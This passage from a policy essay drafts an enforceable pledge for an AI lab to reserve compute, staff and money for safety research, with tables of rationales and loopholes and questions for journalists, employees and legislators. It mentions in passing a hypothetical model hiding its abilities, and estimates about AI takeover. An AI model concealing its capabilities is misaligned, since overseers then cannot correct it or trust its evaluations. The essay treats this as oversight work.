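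The result is close to the 1% to 2% reported by people who knew OpenAI's Superalignment team, but that is a coincidence. Other plausible inputs would give 1% or 5%.

Growth could shrink the share further. If the pledge covers only the chips the lab had on the day of the announcement, and the lab then triples its capacity, the 2% becomes 0.7%.

The choice of hardware reduces safety research's share the most. If the lab gave the team a fifth of each type of chip and changed nothing else, safety research would have 8.9%. Ending just the preemption, or just the relabelling, would raise it to only 3.1%.

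### The pledge in ten clauses

A complete version of the same promise takes about 400 words. The lab can attach longer definitions, such as chip weights and a list of the work that counts.

1. In every quarter from January 2027 to December 2030, the Company reserves for its safety team at least 20% of the weighted chip-hours available to it on owned or rented chips. The total includes idle chips and chips that other firms use to develop its models.
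2. The 20% applies separately to each type of chip, starting 30 days after its first use. Only the head of the safety team may exchange types, or postpone up to two percentage points for one quarter.
3. No other job may preempt the team's jobs. Their median wait is at most 30 minutes, 95% start within eight hours, and a job on all the team's chips of one type starts within a day. Other teams may borrow idle chips and must return them within 15 minutes. Borrowed hours count for up to a quarter of the share.
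4. The team chooses its experiments. It gets full access to every model within three days of the model's first internal use.
5. From January 2028, the Company employs at least 100 more full-time equivalents in safety research than in 2026. Vacancies and AI agents do not count.
6. Each year, the Company spends at least 6% of its research budget on safety research, its highest share in the past two years, and another $50 million on top. Both amounts exclude compute and count costs, not list prices. Unspent money goes to outside safety researchers.
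7. Safety research mainly aims to find or reduce ways that AI could cause serious harm. Moderation, security operations, running monitors and required tests do not count. Work that also makes models more able counts only if the Company publishes the code and results within 60 days.
8. An independent auditor checks complete records every quarter and publishes a report within 45 days. The head of the safety team sends the auditor a signed statement. Anything the Company cannot document does not count.
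9. Missing chip-hours carry over and grow by the same percentage as the total, plus five points. After two quarters, the Company instead pays their market value to outside safety researchers. Each missed service target costs it 5% of the month's chip-hours.
10. A reduction requires two full quarters' notice and published reasons, may not exceed a quarter of any amount in 12 months, and cannot affect a quarter that has begun or an existing debt. If the Company dissolves the team, the auditor takes over its head's powers. An independent foundation co-signs this pledge and may enforce it in court.

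Clauses 1, 5 and 6 set the resources, amounts, bases and periods, and clause 1 also names the recipient. Clauses 2 to 4 set the quality of delivery, clause 7 sets the purpose, and clauses 8 to 10 cover the proof and the consequences.

### Why these numbers

The lab picked 20% when it made its announcement, and nobody knows the right share. Twenty percent of all compute is about five times the share that Anthropic's July estimate implies. ptd considers even 25% too little, but proposes it because companies might accept it.

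Gan's model gives some support for pledging a large share, even if its 75% starting chance of catastrophe is much too high. If the chance is 25% instead, plans that deliver safety compute early reduce it to 14%, a bigger proportional cut than from 75% to 51%. Still, a lab that can't manage 20% should promise less and keep the other clauses.

The staff figure depends on the number of chips. Suppose the lab has 375 capability researchers who use 6,000 chips, or 16 each. At the same ratio, the safety team needs 125 people for its 2,000 chips, and it now has 25. Paying the 100 new people an average salary of $400,000 costs $40 million a year. Overhead at 15% of salaries adds $6 million, which leaves $4 million of the $50 million for outside grants and equipment.

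| Number | Reason |
|---|---|
| Four years, measured by quarter | Hiring a team and running a research programme takes years, and 16 separate deadlines give every shortfall a date. |
| 30 days before a new chip type counts | Engineers need time to get new chips working. The team misses at most a third of one quarter. |
| Two percentage points postponed | This is a tenth of the share, enough for an experiment that starts nine days late. |
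| 30-minute median wait | A researcher can run five one-hour tests in an eight-hour day. With three-hour waits, it would be two. |
| Eight hours for 95% of jobs | A job that a researcher submits in the evening is running by morning. |
| One day for the largest job | The team's own short jobs can finish first. |
| 15 minutes to return chips | Borrowers can save their work. |
| A quarter of the share for borrowed hours | A team that uses its chips 18 hours a day has a quarter of the time left to lend. |
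| Three days for model access | Staff can set up secure access, and the team can still start well before most public releases. |
| 60 days to publish | Researchers have time to write up the work, but the lab can't keep a useful method secret for long. |
| 45 days for the audit report | Smaller US public companies have the same deadline for their quarterly accounts. |
| Five extra points on missing hours | Without them, the lab would lose nothing by delivering late. |
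| Two quarters before payment | Later chips may be useless for the original experiments, while outside researchers can use the money at once. |
| 5% for a missed service target | The team gets back a day and a half of chip time, which a manager will notice but can afford. |
| A quarter of the amount per year | Cutting 20% to below 10% takes three reductions and at least two and a half years, including the notice. |

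### Testing the draft

| Attempt | Clause | Evidence that would show it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 20% of only the chips the lab had in 2026 | 1 | Suppliers' records of how many chips the lab had each quarter | Chips from a supplier the auditor doesn't know about |
| Leave most of the delivery to 2030 | 1, 2 | Quarterly totals | Two percentage points, one quarter late |
| Give the team all the A100s | 2 | Chip-hours by type | An exchange that a manager pressured the head of the team to request |
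| Stop the team's jobs, or leave them in the queue | 3 | The scheduler's records of waits and preemptions | Delays outside the queue, such as slow data storage |
| Refuse requests for extra chips, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did | 1, 3 | Unused or missing hours in the reserved share | Refusals once the team has used its full 20% |
| Keep the newest model from the team | 4 | The dates on which the product and safety teams first used it | A model that only the people who trained it use |
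| Rename moderators as safety researchers | 5, 7 | Pay records, and random questions to staff about their work | Inexperienced hires, and a fixed headcount that shrinks as a share of a growing company |
| Pay with compute at list price, or with money already in the budget | 6 | Earlier budgets and the lab's internal prices | Money the lab would have added anyway |
| Call product research safety research | 7 | The code and later use of a random sample of jobs | Mixed projects with a convincing safety purpose |
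| Move training to a partner | 1 | Contracts, invoices and the origin of training data | A partner that refuses to open its records |
| Report more than the team received | 8 | A signed statement that disagrees with the company's figures | A head who is too loyal or too frightened to object |
| Pay a small fine and carry on | 9 | The balance of missing hours | A lab so short of chips that it prefers to pay |
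| Rewrite the pledge after a miss | 10 | Dated versions of the text | A slow reduction that follows the rules |

These leaks add up, but to much less than under the one-line pledge. Suppose the auditor overlooks 6% of the lab's compute, a tenth of the work that counts is really product research, and the team's jobs keep 90% of their chip time. Safety research then has

20% × 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 15.2%.

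If the team is also too small to use a quarter of its chips, it has 11.4%. That is still more than five times the 2% in the opening example.

### What no clause can guarantee

A company can give a team everything the draft promises even if the team has weak leadership. Kahn reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had lost at least six safety researchers in recent months, besides Sutskever and Leike. Under clause 5, a company could replace everyone who left and still lose the people with the best ideas and the most influence. A yearly outside review of the research would help, though reviewers can't make a company hire well.

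Managers can also ignore what the team finds. If the team discovers in May that a new model hides some of its abilities, and the company releases the model unchanged in June, the company has still kept its pledge. When Leike left OpenAI, he complained about more than chips, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A company could promise to answer every serious finding in writing before a release, and to publish how many findings changed or delayed a model. Anthropic already publishes similar counts for monitoring. According to IT之家, Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, and the roughly 50 most urgent go to human reviewers.

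Clause 1 doesn't clearly cover compute that the lab uses through other companies. Lifland points out that a company could do its AI research with other companies' publicly available models. The lab could argue that those chips belong to a rival that is serving a customer, and leave them out of the base. If it used 100 units of its own compute and 30 of the rival's, 20 units for safety research would be 20% of its own compute but only about 15% of all 130 units. The auditor should ask for the lab's bills for outside models, and the lab should publish their total.

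A minimum for safety research also puts no limit on capability research. The lab could keep the pledge by serving fewer customers and develop dangerous models as fast as before. In Gan's model, taking the chips from capability research instead of from customer service gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, though customers then wait longer for better models. People who mainly want AI development to slow down need a cap on capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. They expect even that to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up stronger rules.

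### If the lab will accept only five clauses

1. Every quarter, safety research gets 20% of the Company's chip-hours on each type of chip that it owns or rents.
2. An independent auditor checks the figures, and the Company publishes the result.
3. Serving customers, moderation, running monitors and required tests do not count as safety research.
4. No other team may stop a safety job that runs within this share.
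5. The Company delivers any missing hours in the next quarter, and gives two quarters' notice before it reduces the share.

The clauses are listed in order of importance, so a lab that insists on dropping something should start from the bottom. The compute clause comes first because compute is easier to verify than most inputs and because this clause closes the largest gap. In the opening example, it would raise safety's share from 2% to 8.9%. The audit clause comes second because without it nobody outside the lab could tell whether the other clauses made any difference.

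Closing the relabelling gap would raise the share to 13.3%, and ending preemption as well would restore the full 20%. Each fix adds the same amount in the example, but relabelling is harder for researchers to notice, so the purpose rule should come first. Make-up delivery should come last because it matters only once someone has found a shortfall.

The short version leaves out staff and money. That is a serious omission for a lab with 25 safety researchers and enough chips for 125. Such a lab should replace the fourth clause with the one on staff, because a team with too few people to use all its chips won't lose much to preemption.

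### Questions to ask about an existing pledge

A journalist can start with questions that have short factual answers:

- What is the percentage a share of, on what date, and how many chip-hours is that?
- How much did safety research get in the quarter before the announcement?
- Which chips does the team have, and can other teams stop its jobs?
- What are the five largest projects that counted, and did any of them go into a product?
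- Who checked the figures, what did the company remove from the report, and did the conclusions depend on it?
- What does the company owe if it falls short?

These questions also apply to pledges to outside researchers. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a five-year pledge of computing "worth" $250 million, which cloud companies in the UK would supply. At $4.50 per chip-hour, the average of $50 million a year buys about 11 million chip-hours, or 1,270 chips running all year. At $2.50, it buys 20 million, or 2,280 chips. A journalist could ask which price NVIDIA used, which chips the researchers will get, and how much is due each year. Because NVIDIA sells AI chips, a journalist could also ask how much of the $250 million will come back to it as sales to the cloud companies.

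Employees know things that no announcement contains. Before talking to an auditor or a reporter, a safety researcher could work through these:

- How long did my last ten jobs wait, and how many of them did another job stop?
- Which experiments did we drop, or never propose, because we expected a refusal?
- When did we get the newest model, and when did the product teams get it?
- Has anyone asked me to describe my work differently in the records?
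- What do my contract and exit agreement let me say, and to whom?

The last question can matter a lot. Kahn reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former staff could lose vested equity just for acknowledging that the ban on criticism existed.

Legislators can demand figures and put the answers on the record. They should ask for numbers unconditionally, unlike the senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024:

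- How many chip-hours of each type did the company have last quarter, and how many did safety research use?
- How many requests for compute did managers refuse from safety researchers, and how many from capability researchers?
- Will the company show the committee the auditor's full report in confidence?
- In which legally binding document has the company included the pledge, and who can enforce it?
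- What notice must the company give before it changes the pledge?

A new proposal in California could make such answers easier to get. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker want to limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving labs can spend on AI that improves itself. The labs would have to file monthly safety reports for independent verification, and a state office would adjust the limits every quarter. To enforce the limits, the state would need to know how each lab divides its compute. Legislators could require the labs to report compute for safety research separately.
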